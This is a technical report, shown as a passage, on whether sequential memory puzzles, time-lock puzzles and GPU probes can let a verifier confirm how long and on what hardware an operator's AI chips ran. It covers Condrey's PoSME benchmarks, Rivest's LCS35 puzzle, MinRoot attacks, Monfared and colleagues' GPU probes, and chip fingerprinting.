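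T counts all hash evaluations, however many processors share them, so a bound on T doesn't by itself bound how long the prover takes. With Argon2, a prover that keeps a seventh of the memory does about 262,000 times the computation but takes only 27 times as long. A verifier who can only measure the time until the answer arrives therefore needs a bound on the work that can't run in parallel. Some of the rebuilding in PoSME has to happen in order, since each address depends on an earlier read, but the theorem doesn't bound how much.

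### What the benchmarks measured

Condrey timed PoSME on 17 CPU platforms, from an Apple laptop chip to rented cloud servers. A step took between 1,783 and 4,047 nanoseconds, so the slowest platform took only about 2.3 times as long as the fastest. Condrey gives a time of 120 to 200 seconds for a full run on modern hardware, but at the slowest measured speed it would take about 270 seconds. A verifier who set the deadline at 200 seconds would therefore reject honest runs on some cloud servers.

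Elsewhere in the paper, Condrey estimates that each step makes nine memory accesses of 50 nanoseconds each. To help judge how fast the best possible prover could be, the table compares this estimate with the benchmarks and with latencies that other researchers measured.

| Basis | Time per step | Time for 2²⁶ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nine accesses at 50 ns (Condrey's assumption) | 450 ns | 30 s |
| Nine accesses at 115 ns (DDR5 on Xeon 6) | 1,035 ns | 69 s |
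| Fastest CPU tested | 1,783 ns | 120 s |
| Nine accesses at 353 ns (H100) | 3,177 ns | 213 s |
| Slowest CPU tested | 4,047 ns | 272 s |
| H100 tested, 64 MiB table | 82,270 ns | 92 min |

The CPUs took four to nine times as long as the nine accesses should take at 50 nanoseconds each. More realistic server latencies explain part of the gap. The Merkle tree may explain more of it, because each write changes 24 hashes in a structure that occupies another gibibyte. Looking up where a program's data sits in physical memory also takes time, which Abadi and colleagues found to be substantial on their handheld.

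Condrey concludes that the CPUs spent over 96% of each step waiting for memory, since hashing took at most 3.1%. But some of the remaining time may have gone to other overheads, which a prover might be able to reduce with better software. If someone built a machine that took 450 nanoseconds per step, it would finish in 30 seconds a run that Condrey expects to take two to three minutes. It would be faster by a factor of four to nearly seven, whereas Condrey puts the advantage of custom hardware at about 1.3.

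The figure of 1.3 is Condrey's estimate of how much faster HBM3 is than DDR5 at random reads, but Condrey's other estimates differ. The April draft gives 2.4, which includes faster hashing, and the revised *Proof of Sequential Memory Execution (PoSME)* (May 2026) gives 1.6 to 2.0. These later figures are based on memory-chip timings and leave out most of the delay between the chip and the processor. In the Xeon Max measurements, HBM was slower than DDR5. HBM might do better with a custom processor, but Condrey notes that nobody sells one designed for this task.

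Condrey's finding that GPUs are 14 to 19 times slower needs even more caution. Condrey ran the puzzle as a single thread on four types of GPU and compared each with the CPU in the same machine. On the H100, a step took 82,270 nanoseconds. Nine dependent reads at the latency that Manjunath and Ramachandra M measured would take about 3,200 nanoseconds, less than 4% of the step time.

So the H100 was doing something other than waiting for its memory, most likely hashing slowly. Each step needs about 20 hashes even without the Merkle tree. If these hashes account for the rest of the time, each took about 4,000 nanoseconds, compared with 3 on a CPU. Condrey blames the GPU's lower clock speed, 1.5 gigahertz against 3.5, but this explains only a factor of about 2.3. A single GPU thread is bad at this kind of work, and the code may have suited the chip poorly. If better code removed most of the hashing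 time, the H100's memory latency would allow a step in about 3.2 microseconds, within the range of the CPUs Condrey tested.

The CPU times in the GPU comparison are puzzling too. A smaller table should make reads faster, but these CPUs took 5,383 to 7,062 nanoseconds per step with a 64-mebibyte table, while all 17 platforms in the main benchmark were faster with a table 16 times as large. The H100 was 46 times slower than the fastest of those platforms. The ratio of 14 to 19 thus depends on which CPU shared a machine with the GPU, so a verifier shouldn't use it to infer which kind of chip produced an answer.

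Condrey also considers a GPU that runs many puzzles at once. An H100 with 80 gibibytes of memory has room for 80 tables. Assuming 20 nanoseconds per read, Condrey calculates that reading from all 80 would use 8.5% of the chip's bandwidth, so the GPU would run out of memory long before bandwidth. At the measured latency of 353 nanoseconds, the reads would use less than half a percent. The limit may be closer to 40 puzzles, since the April draft gives a peak memory use of 2 gibibytes per puzzle once the Merkle tree is included.

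### What changed in the draft standard

The May draft describes a rather different function. Each write now also depends on the causal hashes of the two neighbouring blocks. If a prover has discarded a block and its neighbours, it has to rebuild outwards in both directions until it reaches blocks it kept. Condrey now gives the penalty as

1 + 2ρ(1 − α)² / α

With a write density of 4, the old and new formulas compare as follows:

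| Share of the table kept | Work, April formula | Work, May formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5.5 times | 5 times |
| 1/4 | 7.75 times | 19 times |
| 1/10 | 9.1 times | 65 times |

The list of changes describes the earlier table for a prover with zero storage, which contained the tenfold penalty, as "misleading". The new formula gives a much larger penalty for storing very little, but a slightly smaller one for storing half.

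Condrey also argues that a prover can't do the new rebuilding in parallel, because each block has to wait for its neighbour. Condrey writes that this turns a work penalty into a latency penalty, which is what a verifier needs if it relies on timing. The delay is short, though, when the prover saves only a moderate amount of memory. A prover that keeps half the table has to rebuild about two neighbouring blocks per miss, which adds eight hashes in a row. At 3 nanoseconds each, they take 24 nanoseconds, slightly less than the draft's figure of 26 to 28 nanoseconds for a DDR5 read. If the prover keeps a tenth of the table, the delay grows to about 216 nanoseconds per miss. The proof also assumes that the prover has the full history of every block it kept, and the formula leaves out the memory that this history occupies.

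Two other changes concern hardware. Memory chips are divided into banks, and switching between rows of the same bank takes extra time. The new version directs all the accesses in a step to one bank so the prover faces this delay every time. The verifier can't check whether the addresses really share a bank, because that depends on the prover's machine. The prover also measures how long each step took and hashes that time into the transcript, on the theory that real memory produces irregular timings that a custom chip would lack. But Condrey acknowledges in the same document that a prover can forge timings it reports itself.

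The draft is too inconsistent to implement as it stands. The step function chooses addresses by the new rule, but the verification procedure still recomputes them by the old one, so it would reject almost every honest proof. The procedure also leaves out the timing measurement when it recomputes the transcript. Condrey's list of open problems includes machine-checked proofs and the prover's best strategy for choosing which blocks to keep. The draft was due to expire on 16 November 2026.

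Condrey alone wrote the paper and the drafts, and works for WritersLogic, a company with an interest in the result. Condrey has also drafted a protocol that relies on sequential work functions to show how writing or other content was created. PoSME is meant for a similar use, showing that a computation ran on one device while someone was creating the content. This doesn't make the benchmarks wrong, and Condrey has published the code for others to run. But a verifier would want independent measurements, particularly on GPUs, and a cryptographer's review of the proofs.

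PoSME's main limit, which Condrey states in the paper and both drafts, is that it proves sequential execution but not elapsed time. Condrey considers it impossible to prove elapsed time from the computation without knowing the hardware or using an outside clock.

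## Turn steps into time when the hardware is unknown

To convert a number of steps into a duration, a verifier needs two clock readings and a limit on how fast anyone could perform a step. The clock readings are fairly easy to get, but the limit is much harder to establish, and experts have badly misjudged it before.

### Two clock readings and a speed limit

Suppose the verifier sends a random challenge at noon, and the first step of the puzzle depends on it. The prover can't have started before noon. If a valid proof arrives at ten in the evening, the prover must have finished by then. Let N be the number of steps, v the fastest rate at which any hardware could perform them, and D the time between the first step and the last. Then

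N / v ≤ D ≤ time of receipt − time of challenge

The upper limit needs no assumption about the hardware, but the lower limit is only as good as the verifier's estimate of v.

For example, a verifier that assumes 100 nanoseconds per read might ask for a chain of 360 billion reads, which should take ten hours. A prover whose hardware is five times as fast finishes in two hours. It can then use its machine for something else for eight hours and send the answer when the verifier expects it. Unless the verifier can rule out such hardware, ten hours' worth of steps certifies only two hours of work, and ninety days' worth certifies only 18 days.

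Asking for more steps doesn't help. To certify ten hours, the verifier would have to set a puzzle that takes fifty hours on the assumed hardware, and an honest prover with that hardware would need all fifty. The certified time gets close to the time an honest prover spends only if honest provers have hardware nearly as fast as the best in existence. Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, came to this conclusion in *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*. They write that honest users of a delay function must run high-end custom chips to set a fast baseline. An ordinary AI data centre doesn't have these chips.

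If the ten-hour puzzle comes back after four hours, though, the verifier learns that the prover's hardware is at least 2.5 times as fast as assumed. An answer that arrives on time doesn't show that the hardware is slow, because the prover may have waited.

### Beacons and timestamps as outside clocks

A challenge from the verifier convinces only people who trust the verifier. Another state might suspect an inspectorate of giving a friendly operator the challenge a day early. A public randomness beacon avoids this problem by publishing unpredictable random numbers, usually at regular intervals. The drand network runs one, and Condrey suggests using the hashes of new Bitcoin blocks. Herold and colleagues acknowledge that participants can slightly bias Ethereum's beacon, RANDAO, though they knew of nobody doing so. For a timed test, a slight bias hardly matters as long as the prover can't learn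 the number early.

A trusted timestamp on the answer shows that the work ended before a certain time. Haber and Stornetta described how to time-stamp digital documents in 1991. The prover sends a hash of its answer to a service, which signs the hash together with the current time or adds it to a public record that nobody can rewrite. A beacon value in the first step shows that the work began after an earlier time, so the beacon and timestamp together bound the interval in which the work was done.

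Condrey proposes feeding new beacon values into a long chain at intervals. This stops the prover from starting any part early, but the prover can still start late. Suppose the ten-hour chain takes in a new value every hour. A prover with a speed advantage of five can do nothing for eight hours, then run all ten parts in the last two. If it also has to get a timestamp on its progress every hour, it must work for at least 12 minutes in each hour. The guaranteed total is still two hours, but the verifier knows the work was spread over the whole period.

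Condrey also suggests running the puzzle in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can sign clock readings, but this doesn't help a verifier that trusts neither the host nor the chip. Another suggestion is to feed the puzzle's output into a verifiable delay function, which Condrey expects to give "a mathematical guarantee of the time elapsed". However, a delay function also only counts steps, and the most famous prediction of how long such steps would take was very inaccurate.

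### The time capsule that opened fifteen years early

In April 1999 MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science filled a time capsule for its 35th anniversary. Ron Rivest set a puzzle meant to keep it shut for another 35 years. Solving the puzzle took about 80 trillion squarings, one after another, modulo the product of two secret primes.

In a 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest explained how he chose that number. He estimated that a computer could do 3,000 squarings per second in Java in 1999, and assumed that speeds would rise by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year after that. The Register (2019) quotes the original announcement's forecast that chips would reach clock rates of about 10 gigahertz by 2012.

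Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, found the answer on 15 April 2019. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, he used an ordinary Intel desktop processor and a standard software library for large numbers. A second team, Cryptophage, finished less than a month later with a new squaring algorithm on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. The running times below come from Rivest's *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019), and the other figures follow from them and his forecast.

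| | Squarings per second | Time for 80 trillion at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate for 1999 | 3,000 | about 850 years |
| Rivest's forecast for 2019 | about 65,000 | about 39 years |
| Fabrot's desktop CPU | about 780,000 | 3 years 3 months |
| Cryptophage's FPGA | about 15 million | 2 months |

Rivest was too optimistic about clock rates, since Fabrot's processor ran at no more than 4 gigahertz. His time estimate was wrong because the resources needed for a single squaring had fallen much more than he predicted, as he told MIT CSAIL. Nobody had found a way to avoid doing the squarings in sequence, so the proof of sequential work was sound, but anyone who took the answer as evidence of even ten years of computing could have been wrong by a factor of 60.

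Rivest has since issued a new puzzle with 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many. He said in the talk that he was aiming for 50 years. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives a more cautious figure of at least 15 years.

### When a step turns out not to be sequential

A verifier can also be wrong about whether a step has to be done in sequence. Ethereum's researchers wanted a delay function because the last contributor to each RANDAO value can try several contributions and pick the result it prefers. A long enough delay would prevent it from seeing the results in time to choose. Their first design used squaring, but an audit found an attack on the procedure for generating the modulus. They then moved to MinRoot, which repeatedly takes a fifth root modulo a 256-bit prime.

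The usual way to take such a root needs about 254 squarings in a row. The company Supranational built a chip that took the root in 230 nanoseconds. MinRoot's designers claimed that nobody could go more than twice as fast as the standard implementation, even with an astronomical number of processors.

Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions*, showed that this was wrong. Their attacks use the fact that the root of a product is the product of the roots. An attacker first makes a table of the roots of small primes. When a new number arrives, millions of processors each multiply it by a different number whose root they already know, and look for a product that splits into small primes. Once one of them succeeds, it looks up the roots of those primes and multiplies them together. This takes far less time than 254 squarings:

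| Processors | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 3.7 |
| 2²⁹ (about 540 million) | 20 |
| 2⁵⁴·⁵ | 42 |

These figures leave out the time the processors need to communicate. This is a serious omission because they have to exchange results after every root, and light travels only 70 metres in 230 nanoseconds. Biryukov and colleagues think the wires would probably be too long with more than about a million processors, and they say it is unclear whether anyone could build the attack.

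Even so, the Ethereum Foundation paused its plans and advised against using delay functions in Ethereum for now. Herold and colleagues say that leading cryptographers found the attack during a three-day effort, and that it showed how little anyone knew about which attacks to look for.

A memory puzzle that uses an ordinary hash function has no such algebraic structure, so this attack doesn't apply to it. But Herold and colleagues also point out that few people have studied how much massive parallelism can speed up basic computations, because a small speedup rarely justifies using so many processors. A state trying to deceive a verifier might decide that even a small speedup justifies using them.

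### What mining chips show

Cryptocurrencies have tested memory-hard functions against people with money at stake. Litecoin uses scrypt with a table of only 128 kibibytes, small enough to fit on one chip many times over, and manufacturers were selling custom scrypt machines by 2014. Ethash, which Ethereum used until mining ended in 2022, had a table of more than a gigabyte. That delayed custom hardware, but the manufacturer Bitmain announced an Ethash machine in 2018. A miner tries many inputs independently, so its reads can overlap and its speed is limited by memory bandwidth, which a designer can buy more of.

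RandomX, which the cryptocurrency Monero adopted in 2019, has resisted custom hardware better. It makes miners run randomly generated programs that use so many parts of a general-purpose CPU that a chip designed to run them ends up being much like a CPU. Custom hardware still has some advantage, and Bitmain has sold a RandomX machine since 2023. Condrey's April 2026 paper puts that advantage at two to five times for RandomX, compared with 8 to 16 times for Argon2id.

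Using any of these numbers as the speed advantage in the duration formula would be a mistake, because miners care about hashes per second, per watt or per dollar. A machine that computes a thousand scrypt hashes in parallel is excellent for mining even if it takes longer than a laptop to finish any one of them. Mining history is therefore good evidence that custom chips lower the cost per hash, but weak evidence of how much sooner they would finish a single chain.

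### How long one read takes

Memory latency should be a more stable basis for a speed limit than arithmetic. Condrey cites an estimate that DRAM latency improved only 1.3-fold over two decades, while bandwidth improved 20-fold. The measurements in this literature are consistent with that estimate. A memory read took 140 nanoseconds on Abadi and colleagues' desktop computer in 2003 and takes 100 to 115 nanoseconds on recent servers. By contrast, the best known squaring rate rose about 5,000-fold between Rivest's estimate and the FPGA.

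But a prover benefits from any faster memory, so the size of the puzzle's table matters a lot. The table below adds new measurements to those for the Xeon servers. The H100 figures are from Manjunath and Ramachandra M. For Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which joins two dies into one GPU, Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia’s B200* gives the L1 latency and *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs* (2026) gives the rest. The smallest latency, for a CPU core in Nvidia's GB10 chip, is from Chips and Cheese's *Inside Nvidia GB10’s Memory Subsystem, from the CPU Side*.

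| Where the data sits | Table size | One dependent read |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache of one CPU core, GB10 | up to 512 KB | 3.2 ns |
| L1 cache, H100 | 8 KB tested | 17 ns |
| L1 cache, B200 | up to 216 KB | 19.6 ns |
| L2 cache, Blackwell | 8 MB tested | 136 ns |
| L2 cache, H100 | up to about 20 MB | 145 ns |
| Approaching the L2 limit, H100 | 29–44 MB | 269 ns |
| DDR5, Xeon Max and Xeon 6 | larger than the caches | 101–115 ns |
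| HBM, Xeon Max | larger than the caches | 124 ns |
| HBM on the same die, Blackwell | 256 MB tested | 295 ns |
| HBM, H100 | above 59 MB | 353 ns |
| HBM in the default layout, Blackwell | 256 MB tested | 466 ns |
| HBM on the other die, Blackwell | 256 MB tested | 489 ns |

If a verifier assumed 115 nanoseconds per read but used a 512-kilobyte table, a prover could keep the table in a small CPU cache and read it about 36 times as fast. GPU L2 caches are much less of a problem because they are slower to read than a server's DDR5.

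Large caches on other processors are a more serious concern. *Understanding NVIDIA Grace-Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks* (Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2026) lists 114 mebibytes of L3 cache for Nvidia's Grace CPU. AMD's MI300X accelerator has 256 megabytes of last-level cache, which Chips and Cheese found quicker to reach than the more distant half of the B200's L2. AMD's EPYC 9684X server CPU has 1,152 megabytes of L3 in total, which is more than the gibibyte that Condrey recommends for PoSME. But that cache is split into twelve pieces, so a single core has only 96 megabytes nearby. A table of several gigabytes would leave a wider margin.

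Newer GPUs are not necessarily faster at a chain of reads. Chips and Cheese measured a higher main-memory latency on the B200 than on the H100 or the older A100. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (2026) reports that L2 latency is also higher on the B200 than on the H200, an H100 with more memory.

A verifier can also misjudge the prover's speed by calibrating its test on a GPU's default memory layout. In the Blackwell measurements, the default layout spreads data over the memory of both dies, and a read takes 466 nanoseconds on average. If the prover puts the whole table in the memory next to the die that is reading it, the average falls to 295 nanoseconds. The verifier would then underestimate the chip's speed by a factor of 1.6, even though the prover changed no hardware.

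### Chips without DRAM latency

Some AI accelerators keep their data in SRAM, the type of memory used in caches, on the same piece of silicon as the processors. The anonymous technical notes *NVIDIA Blackwell GPU Architecture* list 230 megabytes of SRAM for Groq's chip and 44 gigabytes for the Cerebras WSE-3, which takes up most of a silicon wafer. Graphcore's second-generation chip has about 900 megabytes. A one-gibibyte table is too large for a single Groq or Graphcore chip, but about 40 would fit on the WSE-3.

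Cerebras may not be able to run a memory puzzle at cache speed, because the wafer's memory is divided among roughly 900,000 small cores, each with about 48 kilobytes of its own. Graphcore's design divides its memory among 1,472 cores. A core can read its own share very quickly, but the next address in a random chain would nearly always lie in another core's share, so the speed would depend on how long a message takes to cross the silicon. Distance can greatly increase read time. The H100's L2 takes 45 times as long to read as the GB10's small cache, although both are SRAM.

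A verifier that wants to treat DRAM latency as the limit can therefore either get a pointer-chase measurement for a gigabyte-sized table on this kind of hardware or require a table of more than 44 gigabytes. An H100 with 80 gigabytes has room for a table that large, but it could do little else while working on the puzzle.

Processing-in-memory raises the same issue. It puts simple processors inside the memory chips, so that data doesn't have to travel to a distant CPU. Condrey projects that this could reduce the latency of a read from about 50 nanoseconds to about 10. If so, the nine memory accesses in a PoSME step would take about 90 nanoseconds, and hashing would add about 60 at Condrey's estimate of 3 nanoseconds per hash. The whole step would take about 150 nanoseconds, roughly a twelfth of the time on the fastest CPU in the benchmarks.

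That projection probably overstates the prover's speed when the table is large. If each small processor sits next to 64 mebibytes of a one-gibibyte table, the next address falls within its own share only one time in 16, and the other requests have to travel elsewhere. So the 10-nanosecond figure, like the latency of a small cache, applies only while the data is nearby. No measurement of a complete puzzle has confirmed the figure yet.

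### One slow chain, or thousands at once

A single chain on an H100 makes about 10 billion reads per hour. Filling the chip's memory bandwidth takes 18,000 chains, which together make roughly 180 trillion reads in the same hour. A single chain would take more than two years to make that many. A verifier therefore cannot infer serial time from the total number of steps unless all the steps belong to one chain.

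The total also depends on how the prover writes its software. Manjunath and Ramachandra M found that the H100's bandwidth peaked when each thread had about two independent loads to issue at a time, and was 35% lower with eight. When many requests were in flight, loads that copied data into the chip's local memory in the background had two to three times the bandwidth of ordinary loads.

Larger tables reduce the number of chains that fit in memory. Condrey calculates that an H100 has room for only 20 chains with four-gibibyte tables. Condrey also estimates that ordinary DDR5 machines provide 10 to 20 times as much room for tables per dollar as accelerators with HBM, so someone who only wanted many answers would do better to buy CPUs. But running even 20 chains at once is enough to make a total step count misleading by a factor of 20.

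The effect is far larger across a data centre. Suppose the operator with 4,000 H100s has to submit puzzle answers that add up to ninety days of work on one chip. If the puzzles are independent, the operator can split them among the chips and finish in 32 minutes. If each puzzle's seed depends on the previous answer, the other 3,999 chips can't speed up the work, and the verifier can apply the duration formula to the whole sequence.

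A large total can still be useful evidence of capacity. If the prover returns answers that took 180 trillion reads, does so within an hour of a fresh challenge, and the tables were too big for any cache, it must have had at least as much memory throughput as one H100, though not necessarily from an H100.

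## Run timed puzzles on GPUs that serve AI models

Monfared and colleagues tried four kinds of timed puzzle on real GPUs, often while the GPU was also running a language model. They wanted to know whether the response times reveal how a GPU is being used when the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor its host. They ran two kinds of puzzle on the T4, a small, older Nvidia data-centre GPU, and the other two on the H100.

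| Probe | Part of the GPU it mainly loads | GPU | What a timely answer is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon2 proof of work | general-purpose cores and memory | T4 | rate of hashing |
| Parallel delay functions | general-purpose cores | T4 | rate of squaring, and the dependent steps in one chain |
| Matrix multiplication | tensor cores | H100 | rate of matrix arithmetic, a hint about the hardware |
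| Memory residency | memory capacity and bandwidth | H100 | a large block of data in the GPU's own memory |

Tensor cores are the units in Nvidia GPUs that multiply matrices. None of the four probes is one long chain of memory reads, so none is strictly a memory-latency-bound proof of sequential work.

### Proof of work: an average rate of hashing

In the first probe, the verifier sends a fresh random value, and the GPU's threads try inputs until one gives an Argon2id hash below a target. The verifier then repeats only the winning attempt. Each attempt fills one mebibyte of memory in a single pass, so its chain is only 1,024 blocks long, and a GPU can make many attempts in parallel. The answers are therefore evidence of how many hashes the prover can compute per second, but weak evidence of serial time. They are also indirect evidence of memory use, because every simultaneous attempt needs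 its own mebibyte. These experiments used a T4, which has ordinary graphics memory, so they don't show how the probe would load an H100's HBM.

Luck decides how long each solution takes. In 1,000 solutions, the times followed the exponential distribution that theory predicts. If the average is ten seconds, about one answer in ten arrives within a second and one in ten takes more than 23 seconds, so a single answer tells the verifier very little. Monfared and colleagues recommend adding up the times of at least 20 answers. The verifier chooses the slowest hashing rate it will tolerate and accepts if

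total time for n answers ≤ χ² / (2 × slowest tolerable rate) + n × network delay

Here χ² comes from a standard statistical table and depends on n and on how often the verifier is willing to reject an honest prover. For 20 answers and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a GPU that is only just fast enough, the limit is 27.9 times that GPU's average solving time. By the same formula, a GPU at 70% of the required speed would pass about half the time, and one at 50% would pass about 7% of the time. The verifier needs more answers to detect smaller shortfalls.

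The researchers then ran language models on the T4 alongside the puzzles. TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and took up about 2 gigabytes, delayed the answers moderately. Qwen2.5-7B, which took up about 9 gigabytes, delayed them more. A verifier could use such a delay as a sign that something else is using the GPU, but the delay doesn't identify the program or show whether the operator declared it.

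### Many delay functions at once

For the second probe, Monfared and colleagues used Wesolowski's verifiable delay function, in which the prover squares a number repeatedly. They gave the GPU a batch of up to several hundred independent chains of squarings, each with its own starting number. The prover can combine the proofs for all the chains into one, so the verifier checks only one proof.

Solving times varied far less than in the lottery, because every chain has a fixed number of steps. Solving times grew almost in proportion to chain length. Adding chains raised the GPU's output until its cores were full. After that, more chains only made the batch take longer.

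The time to finish a batch of independent chains measures throughput. For example, a batch of 256 chains with 2²⁰ squarings each contains 268 million squarings, but the longest dependent sequence is only a little over a million. At the speed of the desktop processor that solved Rivest's time capsule puzzle, and with numbers similar in size to the puzzle's, one chain would take about 1.3 seconds. A prover with 256 such processor cores could finish the whole batch in the same time. A single chain of 268 million squarings would be evidence of a serial run, but it would leave nearly all of the GPU idle.

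Because the chains are independent, the probe is also weak evidence that a GPU did the work. Monfared and colleagues argue that clusters of CPUs would do badly at it, partly because the machines would have to communicate, but they would have little to communicate until they combined their results. The researchers rate the difficulty of outsourcing this probe as medium.

Language models running on the same T4 also slowed the squaring. The size of the slowdown depended on whether a model relied on the general-purpose cores, which do the squaring, or on the tensor cores. This probe may therefore make it harder to notice a model that mostly uses tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in modern language models.

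### Matrix multiplication

The third probe tests the tensor cores directly. Monfared and colleagues cite analyses in which matrix multiplication accounts for more than 90% of a language model's arithmetic. The prover generates two pseudorandom matrices from the verifier's seed, multiplies them on the tensor cores and hashes the product. If the hash is above the target, the prover tries the next pair. Each pair has the same independent chance of success, so solving times again follow an exponential distribution.

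In the H100 experiments, each matrix had 32,768 rows and columns. Multiplying two of them in the ordinary way takes about 35 trillion multiplications. The verifier avoids this with a method that Freivalds published in 1977. To check whether C = A × B, it picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and tests whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

If C is wrong, each test has at least a 50% chance of detecting the error. The researchers used five tests, so a wrong product passes all five with a probability of at most 1 in 32. The five tests take about 16 billion multiplications, roughly 2,000 times fewer than computing the full product.

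One practical difficulty is that the verifier needs all of C, which takes up 4 gibibytes with 32-bit entries, so one answer from each of 4,000 H100s would total about 17 terabytes. Another is that Freivalds' method is exact for whole numbers, but tensor cores normally work with rounded decimals, so the two sides can differ slightly even when the GPU has computed everything correctly. Monfared and colleagues suggest either allowing a small tolerance or using exact modular arithmetic.

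Larger language models slowed this probe more, as they did the first one. Of the four probes, this one is closest to an AI chip's usual work, and a processor without fast matrix units would struggle to run it as quickly. It is still only evidence of throughput. The researchers describe its resistance to outsourcing as very high in one place and rate it as medium in another.

### Checking whether data is in HBM

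The fourth probe tests where data is stored. It works as follows:

1. The operator loads a 60-gigabyte block of random data into the H100's HBM.
2. At a moment the operator can't predict, the verifier sends fresh random values.
3. The GPU runs many small Argon2id computations in parallel and mixes data from the block into them.
4. It hashes all the results together and returns a single short answer.

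The verifier checks both the answer and the response time. If the block is in the host's memory instead of the GPU's own, the GPU must fetch it over PCIe, its link to the host, and the answer arrives late. In 550 trials, Monfared and colleagues found a gap of more than 350 milliseconds between the two cases. They could still tell the cases apart when the challenge came over a network, and when the program had accessed the data in advance to speed up the reads.

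The researchers often describe this as a latency gap, but it comes from bandwidth. At the 353 nanoseconds that others measured for a dependent read on the H100, one chain of 64-byte reads would need about five and a half minutes to get through 60 gigabytes. At the chip's full memory bandwidth, it takes about 20 milliseconds. The probe has many reads in flight at once, so bandwidth sets its speed. PCIe, at a nominal 64 gigabytes per second, is about 50 times slower than HBM. Monfared and colleagues accordingly estimate the delay as

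extra time ≈ amount of data read / bandwidth of the link

By this formula, moving the whole block over PCIe would take nearly a second. A gap of about 350 milliseconds would correspond to moving roughly 22 gigabytes, which suggests that each challenge reads only part of the block.

This probe bears more directly on the claim about memory than on the other four. The evidence applies only to the moments when a challenge arrives, so the researchers wait a random time between 0 and 120 seconds before each challenge. They saw no practical advantage in exponentially distributed waiting times, which would make a challenge equally likely at every moment.

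They also ran the probe alongside language models on the H100. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, did not fit into the available HBM, so part of the challenge block spilled into the host's memory and the answers came noticeably later. A smaller model might not have this effect, because an 80-gigabyte H100 has about 20 gigabytes left beside the block, more than twice what Qwen2.5-7B needed on the T4.

A training run that needs most of a GPU's memory can't share it with the probe's 60-gigabyte block, so the probe is better suited to checking that a supposedly idle GPU isn't holding a large model than to checking a GPU that is supposed to be training one. A verifier could extend the probe to every memory in a machine.

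### What the probes cost a working GPU

Monfared and colleagues measured overheads over ten minutes while language models ran continuously. The three computing probes, which also ran the whole time, drew noticeably more power, took up memory and slowed the models' output of tokens (pieces of text) because they competed with the models for the same circuits.

The residency probe did almost nothing between challenges, which came an average of one minute apart. It ran only about ten times in the ten minutes and had a negligible effect on power and speed. However, it occupies memory, and an operator whose model needs that memory must either shrink the model or accept slower output. The researchers consider this a deterrent to cheating.

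### A fingerprint of the GPU model

A quick answer could come from a different model of GPU than the one the operator declared. To rule this out, Monfared and colleagues propose identifying the GPU model from small rounding errors.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* with two matrices of 100 by 100 entries, one filled with 0.02 and the other with 0.005. They multiply matching entries and add up the results. The exact answer is 1, but an A100, the H100's predecessor, gave about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

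The proposed fingerprint builds on *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* by Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024). They run the same input through a small neural network in batches of different sizes. The outputs should be mathematically identical, but the software's order of calculation varies with batch size, which produces tiny differences. A hash of these differences is the fingerprint. Monfared and colleagues use it as a key to scramble the whole 60-gigabyte block, so that the wrong model of GPU should end up with the wrong data.

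The errors depend on the chip's design and the software it runs, so two H100s running the same software make the same errors and have the same fingerprint. Monfared and colleagues accept this, and their threat model allows a prover to outsource the work to another GPU of the same model. This is a serious gap for a verifier who is counting GPUs, because an undeclared H100 could respond in place of a declared one.

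The fingerprint also doesn't always identify the GPU model. Monfared and colleagues write that the errors "uniquely characterize" a GPU model, but Clifford and colleagues measured several exceptions. Nvidia's A40, RTX A6000 and RTX 3090 Ti shared one fingerprint, and the L40S and RTX 6000 Ada shared another. The RTX A4000 and RTX 4000 Ada, which belong to different generations, shared a fingerprint under one software version but not under a later one. The H100's fingerprint also changed between those versions, so the verifier would have to specify the software exactly. Clifford and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable attacker could get around any of their methods used alone, and Monfared and colleagues say that theirs is not a secure way to tie an answer to a type of GPU.

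Rounding errors can also show up in the text a language model writes. According to *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024), Schlögl and colleagues first identified hardware fingerprints of this kind in 2021. Wimbauer and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise three types of GPU (H100, A100 and L4) from a model's answers alone. When the model chose its most likely word every time, the classifier was always right, and as few as 113 prompts were enough. When the model picked its words partly at random, average accuracy fell to between 58% and 78%, compared with 33% for guessing. This approach tests the hardware during inference, without a separate puzzle. But it requires reference machines for every combination of hardware and software the verifier wants to recognise, and it too identifies only the type of GPU.

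To tell individual GPUs apart, a verifier needs something that varies from chip to chip, such as timing. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, measured how long each of the L40's 142 processor groups took to read from the L2 cache. Two L40s had almost the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across the groups differed enough for a classifier to tell the two chips apart every time. The pattern did not change after an hour at full load. Two chips are a very small sample, though, and a verifier who trusts neither the host nor the GPU can't rely on measurements from a program running on that GPU.

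In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) identify individual GPUs by having each chip's processor groups race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the groups reach the counter differs from chip to chip, so it can serve as a fingerprint. The verifier's seed changes the race, so an operator can't resend an old result. Tested on 24 H200s with eight recorded runs per chip and seed, the method matched a new run to the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and every time when it used the better match of two runs. Someone would have to record every chip before its sale. Tee and Happel have not yet shown whether the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, move and change temperature, or whether an adversary could simulate a chip fast enough to answer in its place.

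### SAGE, and what it takes to set a time limit

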